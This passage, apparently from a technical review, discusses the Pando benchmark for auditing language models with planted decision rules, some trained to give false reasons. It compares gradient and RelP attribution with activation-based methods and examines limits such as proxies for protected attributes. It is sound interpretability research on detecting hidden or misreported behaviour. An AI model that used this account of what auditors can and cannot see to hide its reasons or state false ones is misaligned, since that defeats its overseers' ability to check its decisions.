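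A rule like "yes if the car is used and costs less than $40,000" has one yes ending and three no endings, so the requirement largely excludes it at depth 2. Excluding such rules makes the test easier for gradients. Under this rule, price doesn't affect the answer for a new car, so a score computed for a new car could miss it. In the Toyota and BMW rule, changing either field always changes the answer. Deeper trees can include fields that matter only for some inputs, which may explain part of the drop in recall.

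Wang and colleagues also calculated the best accuracy that any one-field rule could reach on each model's 100 inputs. This averaged 80.3% at depth 3 and 70.5% at depth 4, compared with the auditor's 70.9% and 60.8% using RelP. The comparison is unfair to the auditor, because the best one-field rule is chosen with all 100 answers in view and some rules will fit partly by luck. But it suggests that when a model's decision rule was complicated, the auditor often did worse than a well-chosen one-field rule would have.

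### When the model gives reasons

When the models had learned to give true reasons, asking for them worked best. The researchers had the model generate ten tokens after "yes, because" or "no, because" and showed the result to GPT-5.1 with the examples.

| Information besides the ten examples | Accuracy, true reasons | F1, true reasons | Accuracy, false reasons | F1, false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
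| The model's stated reason | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 80.5 ± 2.9 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 56.2 ± 4.3 |
| RelP scores | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 75.7 ± 3.1 | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient scores | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 71.4 ± 3.4 | 77.6 ± 2.2 | 73.7 ± 3.1 |
| None | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 60.1 ± 3.9 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 64.2 ± 3.9 |

True reasons do only slightly better than RelP, and the intervals overlap. The gap might have been wider if replies had not been limited to ten tokens, which are hardly enough to name three or four fields and their values.

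False reasons lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and F1 by 8.0 compared with examples alone. GPT-5.1 could check the reasons against the ten answers, which probably limited the damage. The auditor mentioned fields from the false reasons at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. With RelP scores, the rates were 5.7% and 5.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Training a model to give false reasons therefore did not noticeably bias the RelP results towards the wrong fields.

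RelP's accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 79.7% in all three conditions, while the accuracy of the stated reasons ranged from 73.1% to 81.8%. This consistency is the strongest argument for RelP, because nobody told the auditor which condition it was in, and a real auditor would not know either.

### A search that uses only the examples

The auditor with no scores is a weak baseline if GPT-5.1 uses the examples poorly, so Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that doesn't use a language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten answers, and predicts each new answer by a majority vote of the rest.

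| Method | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | All 720 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Tree search | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.3 |

The tree search did about as well as plain gradients and, in the condition with false reasons, about as well as RelP. (Zhong and colleagues list embedding gradients as its tool in the README for their code, but the procedure in the paper has no step that uses them.)

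The program is given the fact that the rule is a decision tree with at most four levels. GPT-5.1 doesn't have this information, and an auditor rarely would. Still, the results show that the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them. Some of the gain from field scores may come from helping GPT-5.1 use that information, so the 2.9-point gain from gradients isn't clear evidence that they add information found only in the model's internals.

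The scores do better when the goal is to name fields. Across all 720 models, average F1 was 76.6% for RelP, 72.9% for gradients, 68.4% for the tree search and 62.0% for examples alone. The comparison with the tree search is approximate because the search doesn't produce a written rule. Zhong and colleagues instead counted a field as named if the surviving trees used it more often than the average field.

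### An automated search for a better auditor

To see how much room for improvement remained, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, try to build a better auditor. It tested 78 versions in about 25.5 hours for around $600. It started from an auditor that combined plain gradients with the model's stated reasons, and it soon replaced the gradients with RelP.

Most of the later improvements changed how the auditor used the scores. For example, the final version takes the highest-scoring fields, looks for thresholds that fit the ten examples, and gives the resulting one-field rules to GPT-5.1 as candidates. It also asks GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other attempts, including some that used sparse autoencoders, attention weights and hidden states.

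| Models | RelP accuracy | Final accuracy | RelP F1 | Final F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no reasons | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Other scenarios, no reasons | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| All scenarios, false reasons | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

The gains are small, and most are within the margin of error. The first row is also the least reliable, because Claude Code developed the auditor on car models. The search did not find a better source of information than RelP, but the rules didn't allow new inputs, so the researchers turned down Claude Code's proposal to change field values and see how the model responded.

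In the final version, if the top field's score is more than 1.5 times the second, the program writes that field's name into the start of the model's reason. This change makes the evidence look more independent than it is, because a reason obtained this way repeats the ranking and can't confirm it. In the model that decides by miles per gallon (mpg) alone, mpg easily passed that threshold for the car with 35 mpg, so the program would have supplied "no, because the mpg" and left the model to add "is 35". GPT-5.1 then received the full sentence as the model's own reasoning. For the car with 25 mpg, price scored highest, and the recorded reason was the price, which the rule ignores.

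### Other training data and repeated runs

The evidence that RelP outperforms plain gradients is weaker than the evidence that both methods outperform examples alone. Zhong and colleagues trained two more sets of car models, one on a single fixed sentence and one on a list of names and values. This table averages accuracy over the three explanation conditions.

| Text used in training | RelP | Gradient | Examples only |
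|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 sentence patterns | 78.6 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| One fixed sentence | 76.1 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| A list of names and values | 76.9 | 76.9 | 72.7 |

RelP was clearly better only for the models trained on varied sentences, the ones used in the main results. Its lead also shrank when the researchers mixed general text into the training data. At depths 1 to 3, it fell from 5.4 points to 0.4 with instruction-following data and to 1.1 with web pages. The plain gradient is therefore a reasonable choice when RelP is hard to implement, at least for predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues don't report F1 for these tests, so RelP may still be better at finding fields.

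A single run of the auditor can be misleading even when the averages are stable. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP auditor five times on each of two models. For a rule based only on year, it found the right rule every time. For a rule based on mpg, interior and horsepower, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it never found all three fields. Three of its five written rules used interior and price, although price isn't in the planted rule. This error might have occurred because price tends to get a high RelP score even when a model ignores it, but it could also have come from the ten examples.

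Training can affect the results in other ways. *Pando*'s training left the models somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on models with planted behaviour depend strongly on the training method. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method and tested whether changes in general ability correlated with changes in the auditor's accuracy. They found no correlation for plain gradients and a weak one for RelP that was no longer significant after they corrected for testing nine tools.

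All of these results come from one small model family and use rules with at most four fields, all stated explicitly in the text. Wang and colleagues also built a more realistic test, in which the larger Llama-3.1-8B makes medical decisions biased by a patient's race, sex or age, but they did not try gradient or RelP scores on it. In real decisions, the deciding factor may be something no single field states, such as whether an applicant seems reliable. According to the recap of *Pando*, the benchmark's negative results deserve more trust than its positive ones.

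## What activation-based methods show about the same fields

The benchmark's negative results are for methods that start from activations, the vectors a model computes between its input and its answer. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the output of one such method at a time, along with the usual ten examples. None of the methods reliably helped it find the rule. Part of the reason may be how the researchers turned activations into the evidence about fields that GPT-5.1 received.

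### What each method reads

Most of the methods read the *residual stream*, a vector at each position in the text. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from it.

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, computes those logits after each layer by applying the model's final calculation to the residual stream at that point. This gives a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped there. Zhong and colleagues listed the top 50 words at the last token for each of the 26 layers and noted where the yes-or-no decision settled. For the used BMW, "yes" has the highest logit by layer 12. The other leading entries in the layers they print are mostly punctuation and variants of "yes" and "no", and none of them names a field.

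A related method takes the last position's vector at each layer and lists the 30 tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar direction.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Zhong and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, with automatically written feature descriptions from the website Neuronpedia. They used a gradient to score how strongly each feature pushed the answer towards yes or no, then gave GPT-5.1 the top features in each layer. For the BMW, the strongest feature in the last layer is described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The second concerns legal standards and the third has no description, so a reader could not connect these features to the car's condition.

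Another version favoured features that were active on the listing but rare elsewhere, and kept those whose descriptions contained words such as "brand" or "price". This reduced the features for the BMW from about 520 to about 137, with more promising descriptions. In layer 18, the feature described as "describing condition" scored 40.6, but "certain model year" scored 40.3 and "car brands and models" 34.4. In layer 23, a feature for the BMW brand scored 101. The listing mentions a condition, a year and a brand, so these features would be active whichever field the rule used.

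*Circuit tracing*, which Ameisen and others described in 2025, is meant to follow the model's computation. It replaces each feed-forward step with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the step's output from its input through a few active features. It then draws a graph from the input tokens to the answer, with weighted connections that show how much one feature promotes or suppresses another. The graphs were too large for GPT-5.1 to read whole, so Zhong and colleagues kept the features that seemed relevant to the fields and cut the text off at about 200,000 tokens.

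### Accuracy and field F1

This table compares the methods with an auditor that saw only the ten examples. "None", "true" and "false" refer to the reasons the models had learned to give.

| Information besides the ten examples | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false | F1, none | F1, true | F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
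| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |

No activation-based method improved on the examples alone by more than 0.5 points of accuracy or 1.6 points of F1 in any condition. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2.3 points for accuracy and ±4 for F1, so these gains are indistinguishable from zero. Circuit tracing fell 1.7 points below the examples-only accuracy for models without reasons and 2.3 points below it for models with true reasons, although Zhong and colleagues summarise the methods as staying within about one point of it. On rules with a single field, adding a circuit trace to the examples lowered F1 from 92.5 to 86.2.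 A very long, mostly irrelevant document can apparently distract the auditor from a pattern it would otherwise find.

Autoencoder features may have helped a little with harder rules. For models without reasons, they raised F1 from 44.5 to 50.6 at depth 3 and from 34.0 to 38.0 at depth 4, but lowered it at depth 2. The intervals at each depth are about ±5 or more. RelP reached 67.9 at depth 3 and 56.7 at depth 4.

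### What makes the scores vary

These results depend on how well GPT-5.1 used each method's output. To compare the methods more directly, Zhong and colleagues used each method to give every field a number, then examined what made the numbers differ. They used 80 car-purchase models and the five fields with two possible values. For gradients and RelP, they used the usual field score. For the logit lens, they used the logit of the field's name, such as "colour", and for autoencoders, they added up the active features whose descriptions mention the field.

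They then measured how much of the variation in these numbers each of three facts explained: which field it was, its value, and whether the rule used it. They added the facts in that order, so the last column below gives the additional share explained by whether the rule used the field, after accounting for the field and its value.

| Method | Which field | Added by its value | Added by whether it is in the rule |
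|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Autoencoder, features rare elsewhere | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

More than half of the variation in RelP scores comes from whether the rule uses the field. Nearly half of the variation in logit-lens scores comes from which field is being scored, and almost none comes from whether the rule uses it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the computation of the decision, while the other methods mostly show how the model represents the task. For example, an activation can show that the car is second-hand without showing whether the answer would change if it were new.

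The logit of "condition" averages −4.0 when the rule ignores condition and −3.3 when the rule uses it. For "brand", the averages are −9.9 when ignored and −9.5 when used, so an unused condition scores far above a used brand. When we compare each field's average when unused with every other field's average when used, the unused field has the higher logit in 42 of 90 comparisons, close to the 45 we would expect from guessing. Gradient scores gave six such errors and RelP gave none.

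These fixed differences between fields don't fully explain why the activation-based scores fail, because the scores still fail when the same field is compared across models, which removes those differences. In that comparison, Zhong and colleagues report an average area under the ROC curve of 0.50 for the logit lens and 0.50 to 0.51 for the autoencoder scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The autoencoder features ranked by gradient did no better, even though they had hardly any bias towards particular fields.

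The logit lens did give areas different from 0.5 for some individual fields. The area was 0.65 for horsepower and only 0.22 for colour, meaning that the word "colour" usually had a lower logit when the rule used colour. Zhong and colleagues count both as statistically significant, but each field is in the rules of only about 20 of the 80 models, and ten listings from one model aren't independent evidence. I would need to see these differences repeated on new models before drawing conclusions from them.

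The variance analysis also overstates how well the gradient methods do, because it leaves out the five number fields, whose typical scores differ most. For gradients, the out-of-rule averages vary about five times as much across all ten fields as across the five in the analysis. For RelP, they vary nearly nine times as much. Being in the rule also has a larger effect on some number fields, so the averages alone aren't enough to calculate the shares for all ten fields.

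### Whether the comparison was fair

Gradient methods had a practical advantage because they score input tokens. The researchers could add up these scores by field and give GPT-5.1 a ranking, with a hint that high-scoring fields were likely to matter. For the other methods, GPT-5.1 received lists of words, features or connections and had to work out what they implied about the fields. Zhong and colleagues tried to address this by adding the logits of the field names to the logit-lens output. On 160 car and film models without reasons, accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary logit lens and 74.0% for the examples alone.

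A low logit for "colour" is weak evidence in any case. The logit lens shows which word the model is close to outputting, and a model trained to answer yes or no isn't trained to name fields. Its activations could contain the rule in a form that no word in its vocabulary expresses.

Single words are also ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has one output vector for "bug", which covers both insects and software faults, so a high logit doesn't show which sense is involved. Some newer lenses transform the activation with a map fitted to a collection of text, and He and colleagues found that the choice of text can change the result. On Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted to English and to Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt at one layer, while lenses fitted to different samples of the same language differed for at most 10% of prompts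 there. The logit lens in *Pando* has no fitted map, so it avoids this particular problem.

The readout position also matters. The logit lens and the token comparison use only the last token, while gradient scores cover every token in every field. By the last token, the model may have combined the fields into an answer and dropped the details. Circuit tracing covers the earlier positions too, so its poor results suggest that position isn't the only obstacle. However, Zhong and colleagues didn't run the logit lens on the field tokens.

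Another limitation of the autoencoders is that they were trained on the original Gemma, before fine-tuning added a rule. If fine-tuning created new directions in the activations, the autoencoders may have no features for them. Zhong and colleagues addressed this indirectly by mixing one part general text with every four parts car listings in the fine-tuning data, to keep the activations closer to the original model's. The table gives accuracy for car models without reasons at depths 1 to 3.

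| Information besides the ten examples | Car listings only | With instruction data | With web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 80.8 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Logit lens | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| Token similarity | 80.6 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| The model's stated reason | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Nothing | 80.3 | 83.0 | 78.4 |
| Gradient scores | 82.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |

Autoencoder features still didn't help much, but in the web-page column the logit lens beat the examples alone by 4.4 points, a bigger gain than gradients achieved in the main results. That column is therefore less clear than Zhong and colleagues suggest when they say the activation-based methods stayed near the baseline. However, the baseline was unusually low, at 88.0% on single-field rules compared with 98.7% without the mixing, and the models' stated reasons improved on it by almost as much. With 60 models and no reported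 intervals, the logit lens gain could be chance, but it is the only result in the paper that gives some reason to try the method again. The test didn't include circuit tracing, and nobody trained new autoencoders on the fine-tuned models, which would be the direct way to answer the question.

The choice of feature-selection method made little difference. On the 160 car and film models, four other methods gave accuracies between 72.3% and 73.6%, but all of them relied on the same written descriptions. When Zhong and colleagues ranked features by gradient, the descriptions mentioned any given car field only 0.2 to 0.3 times per listing on average. A score based on those mentions would be near zero even if the features fully encoded the rule. Matching words can also create false signals. Descriptions of features chosen for being rare elsewhere mentioned "condition" about 110 times per listing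 when the rule ignored it, perhaps because many descriptions use that word in other senses. They did not mention "colour" at all.

The problem with circuit tracing may mainly be how its output is presented. Zhong and colleagues list better ways of delivering that output to an auditor as future work. They also describe a similar "tool-to-agent gap" in AuditBench, the 2026 benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, where a tool can turn up relevant evidence without leading the investigating agent to the right conclusion. AuditBench can't separate this gap from the elicitation confounder, because its auditors could ask the model as many questions as they liked.

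These particular readouts, with these descriptions, don't seem to reveal which fields matter, but the activations may still contain that information. Claude Code spent four and a half hours on an automated search for ways to use the activations, and every attempt made the auditor worse. This doesn't settle whether the information is there, but it shows that there is no obvious fix.

### Editing an activation instead of reading it

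Changing a model's activations and measuring how its answer changes can give evidence about a decision. *Activation patching* does this with two prompts. For example, two car listings might differ only in condition, with Δ at 3 for the used car and −3 for the new one. We run the model on the used car's listing, but replace the internal vector at one layer and one position with the corresponding vector from the new car's run. If Δ falls to −2, that vector carries most of the difference between the two answers. If Δ stays at 3, whatever differs there has no effect on this decision.

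In symbols, for an internal state n:

effect of n = Δ(used car, with n copied from the new car) − Δ(used car)

This is a measured effect, obtained without describing what the state means, but each state requires a separate run of the model. With 26 layers and a 50-token prompt, testing the residual stream alone takes 1,300 runs for one pair of listings.

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each state by the ordinary gradient. RelP uses its modified gradient instead. Patching the embedding of the word "used" amounts to replacing the word in the text, so attribution patching then gives the first-order estimate for a changed field from the chapter on field scores. Gradient norms and patching therefore both measure how Δ responds to a change, but the norm covers the most damaging small change instead of a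 chosen one.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked how well the estimates match the effects measured by real patching. They used 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another, with the two names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Feed-forward: gradient | Feed-forward: RelP |
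|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
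| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP's estimates were closer to the results of real patching than the ordinary gradient's in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both estimates were very good. The improvement was greatest for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 large, where the ordinary gradient was useless. Both methods did poorly on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, so RelP's accuracy on small models may not hold for the much larger ones that auditors care about.

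On Gemma 2 2B, the model used in *Pando*, the ordinary gradient already worked well for attention and feed-forward outputs. RelP's advantage was mostly in the residual stream, where its correlation was 0.77 against 0.39 for the gradient. This result is the most relevant to field scores because the residual stream begins with the token embeddings. It fits with RelP's better results on planted rules, though it covers all the layers together and comes from a task about names. Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that is always ten times too large still gets a correlation of 1. That error doesn't affect ranking, but it does matter for predicting how far Δ will move.

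Autoencoder features can be useful when researchers measure their effects this way. In a second test, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the features that affected the choice of verb. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. RelP chose features about as well as ten-step integrated gradients and used much less computation.

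The same test revealed a weakness of autoencoders. Their features never reproduce an activation exactly, and researchers usually keep the remainder as an error term. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. The error terms therefore contained something the model needed, which can't be identified from feature descriptions.

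### Choosing features by correlation or by effect

Someone looking for the features behind a decision usually starts by checking which ones are active when the model gives a certain answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this can fail. If two internal numbers are equal on every prompt and the output copies the second, a regression of the output on the first gives a slope of 1, even though editing the first doesn't change the output. The data can't show which number the output copies, because the two are always equal.

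They prove in general that records of activations and outputs don't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a direction the records never cover. An estimate based on those records can get even the sign of the effect wrong. The proof assumes we know nothing else that would restrict how the model might respond. This limit is serious with few prompts, because ten listings can differ from one another in at most nine independent directions, while Gemma's residual stream has more than two thousand. A gradient avoids the limit because it is computed from the model's weights and covers every direction at the current input.

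In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method based on activations and outputs ranked one feature first, but switching that feature off hardly changed the probability. Switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Gradients predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

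Guo and colleagues provide broader evidence from four models and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. When they switched off single features, gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed. Predictions from a regression on the feature's activity were right in only 17% to 35%. This is below chance, partly because of the scoring. The regression uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active elsewhere in the text, and Guo and colleagues count this as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real effect that the regression missed in this way. *Pando*'s last-token readouts could have the same limitation.

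Gradient estimates of a feature's effect matched very small edits almost perfectly and usually got the sign right for edits as large as the feature's highest observed activity. At five times that size, most of the estimates were off by more than half. Gradients were much better than the activation-based ranking or the regression at picking which candidate feature would have the largest effect. In 28 tests with edits equal to the feature's highest observed activity, the gradient estimate picked the right feature 16 times, the activation-based ranking three times and the regression once.

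None of this work involves hidden decision rules, but it points to the same division as the results on fields. It also explains why using a gradient somewhere in the method isn't enough. In *Pando*, ranking autoencoder features by gradient does measure their effect on the answer, but the link from a feature back to a field is lost because it depends on a written description. A gradient at the input needs no description, since each token already belongs to a known field.

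### Learning which parts matter

A gradient estimates the effect of changing one part of a model, such as an attention head, while the others stay fixed. When several parts do the same job, removing any one of them may have no effect, and the estimates can miss all of them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a ranking directly. The method gives each part an adjustable score. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves the k highest-scoring parts mostly unchanged, and shifts the rest towards their values from another prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the final ranking should work for both small and large sets of parts.

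The method averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests such rankings on four language models. The runner-up averaged 1.95. In their own tests, Arora and colleagues found that the method beat every alternative they tried by a statistically significant margin, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and direct patching of one part at a time.

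The size of that lead may be misleading because the benchmark can reward exaggerating the answer as well as preserving it. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the others and measures how much of the gap between the two answers' logits remains. Keeping the whole gap scores 1, but a partial model can produce a wider gap than the full model and score well above 1. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second measure, which counts how often the original answer still has the higher logit and gives more weight to small sets of parts. On that measure, integrated gradients scored close to the new method or slightly above it, depending on the kind of part.

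AttnLRP's rankings resembled those from the learned method and from direct patching. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from these, mainly for feed-forward steps and hardly at all for attention heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found the ordinary gradient least reliable for feed-forward steps in most of the models they tested. Results from two groups using different tests therefore support modified propagation rules, at least for ranking a model's internal parts.

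It is an open question whether a learned ranking would find fields better than RelP, because Arora and colleagues rank parts of the model rather than parts of a record. The method might offer little for a car listing, because ten fields give only 1,024 ways to keep some and replace the others. A small model can process all of them for a pair of listings, so there is no need to learn a ranking first.

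## What a high or low field score does not show

An auditor can compute every field score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the ranking. A field's top rank does not show which of its values the model prefers, and a field ranked last may still decide some of the cases. Some of these problems are visible in the scores, as when a field's score jumps from one listing to the next, but others are not, as when a model discriminates through a proxy for the protected field.

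### Direction and threshold

Suppose one model has the margin Δ and another has the margin −Δ. If one buys only cars under $40,000, the other buys only cars over $40,000. Their gradients have opposite signs but the same lengths, so every field gets the same score in both models on every listing, and scoring more listings can't distinguish them. Gradient times input differs between the two, but its sign doesn't show the effect of raising the price.

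The scores are also a poor guide to where the threshold lies. A margin that switches from yes to no over a narrow range is steepest there, so a field should score highest near its threshold. This was only partly true of the model that decides by miles per gallon. Its RelP score for that field was higher just above the threshold than far above it, but very low just below it.

The answers themselves are more useful here, because the auditor can sort the listings by the highest-scoring field and see where the answers change. In this model, the yes at 30 mpg and the no at 35 mpg place the cut between those values. If the answers switch back and forth along the sorted list, other fields are probably involved, and the cuts are much harder to find.

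### Two sufficient reasons

Suppose the rule is "yes if the car is used or costs less than $40,000". The used BMW at $37,259 meets both conditions. Changing it to a new car leaves the answer at yes, and so does raising the price above $40,000 instead.

We can see what happens to the gradient with a simple formula. Let a be 1 for a used car and 0 for a new one, let b be 1 for a price below the cut and 0 for a price above it, and let both vary smoothly in between:

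Δ = 10·tanh(2(a + b)) − 5

| Conditions met | Δ | Slope for a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| One | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Neither | −5.0 | 20 |

When both conditions hold, both fields have almost no slope, though together they account for the whole difference between yes and no. This resembles saturation, but a more accurate estimate of the effect of changing one field wouldn't help, because that effect is tiny. The low scores are misleading only if someone takes them to mean that neither field matters.

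Integrated gradients seem to solve the problem. With a baseline where neither condition holds, they give each field 5.0. But now change the rule to "yes if the car is used *and* costs less than $40,000", with

Δ = 5 − 10·tanh(2(2 − a − b))

Integrated gradients again give each field 5.0 for the same BMW and baseline. But changing just one field turns the answer to no under the "and" rule and leaves it unchanged under the "or" rule. The plain gradient distinguishes the two rules, with a slope of 20 for each field under "and" and 0.03 under "or".

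Redundancy may show up as a confident answer for which no field scores much above its usual level. If redundancy is the cause, the scores should rise in listings that meet only one of the conditions. *Pando* provides little evidence about how often this happens, because its requirement for balanced answers largely excludes "or" rules with two fields.

### Fields that matter on one branch

A model might judge most cars by their condition but judge cars with eight or nine seats by their colour. Seat counts in the car listings are spread evenly from two to nine, so colour matters for a quarter of the cars. A random sample of ten listings would include no such car about 6% of the time, or 26% of the time if the exception covered only nine-seaters.

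Averaging can hide colour even when the sample includes the exception. Across the 80 car models, colour's RelP score averages 10.0 when it is in the rule and 1.8 when it is not. If colour got the first score where the rule uses it and the second elsewhere, its mean would be about 3.9, well below the 7.3 that price averages in models that ignore price. Dividing each field's mean by its own out-of-rule average helps, since colour would then score about 2.1 and price about 1.0.

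The clearest sign that a field matters only under some condition is a low score in most listings and a high score in a few. An auditor who compares those few may notice that they all have eight or more seats. Zhong and colleagues expect random inputs to often miss informative branches when rules are complicated, and they suggest letting the auditor choose each new input based on earlier answers. Their trees are a mild test of this problem because every path checks all of the rule's fields. Real lending rules have exceptions, such as considering a guarantor only when the applicant has no credit history.

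### Proxies for a protected attribute

A low field score for sex does not show that a model treats men and women alike. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone who works part-time, approves everyone else, and ignores the applicant's sex. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men who apply work part-time, the model approves 40% of the women and 80% of the men. The score for sex would be close to zero, correctly, because changing "female" to "male" in the record would not change the decision.

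The gradient describes how the model responds when one word in a record changes and every other field stays the same. Questions about discrimination usually concern people as well as records, and if an applicant's sex had been different, her job and income might have been different too. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attribution with the causal effect of a feature, and they describe all gradient-based methods as measuring associations relative to a reference distribution. That description seems too broad, because a plain gradient uses no reference distribution and measures a real, though local, effect on the model.

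Comparing outcomes between groups can reveal a proxy that field scores miss. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) did this in *Accept or Deny?* for ten language models that judged loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They measured the difference in approval rates between men and women, both among all applicants (statistical parity) and among only those whose true label was positive (equality of opportunity). With the default format and no worked examples in the prompt, the largest gap in equality of opportunity was 0.17, for Gemma-2-27b-it on the American data.

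These measures need a lot of data. The test sets had between about 120 and 290 applicants, and random answers produced gaps of 0.38 on the German data and 0.35 on the American data, larger than the gap for any of the language models. A gap of zero isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also has no gap. An auditor with enough cases could use outcomes to find a gap, then use field scores to look for fields that might produce it.

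### The case of Loan_ID

Azime and colleagues also tried to find out which fields the models used, and found that Loan_ID influenced most decisions on the American data. This field holds a code such as "LP002101", which no loan officer would consider evidence that someone will repay. Whether the finding is alarming depends on how they measured influence.

The researchers used Captum to replace tokens with values from the test set and measure the effect on an assumed answer, without using gradients. They tested only medium-sized open models and describe their attribution results as inconclusive. Other fields showed no consistent pattern across models on the Ghanaian and German data.

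A code could score high without affecting the decision for several reasons. If replacement values follow their frequencies in the test set, a two-valued field will often keep its original value, which would lower its average effect, while a code will almost always change. The code also has more characters than "Yes" or "No", so replacing it may disturb the text more. And if the target is a single assumed answer, the score includes any effect that "Y" and "N" share, which would cancel out in the decision margin.

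A field can also rank first when no field matters much. With the default format and no examples in the prompt, all ten models predicted repayment less well than a simple logistic regression, so they may have made little use of the informative fields. Loan_ID could then rank first with an effect too small to change any answer.

But the models may really have relied on the applicant codes. The data come from a public Kaggle dataset, and a model that had seen it in training could have memorised some outcomes by their codes. If so, swapping two applicants' codes should sometimes change the answers, and replacing real codes with invented ones in the same format should remove any accuracy gained from memorisation. If the model reacts to unfamiliar digits, real and invented codes should have similar effects, and the effects of real codes should be unrelated to their applicants' outcomes. If the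 score is an artefact of the method, swapping codes should hardly change Δ. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes "The car is used, so it qualifies" and then "yes". A backward pass from the answer holds that sentence fixed. With the sentence fixed, changing "used" to "new" in the listing might barely change Δ, because the model can take the conclusion from its own text. If the model started again with the edited listing, it might write a different sentence and answer "no".

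The missing part has an exact form. Write x for the record and r for a possible reasoning text. The probability of a yes is the sum over all texts of P(r | x)·P(yes | x, r), and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇P(yes | x) = Σ P(r | x)·∇P(yes | x, r) + Σ P(yes | x, r)·∇P(r | x)

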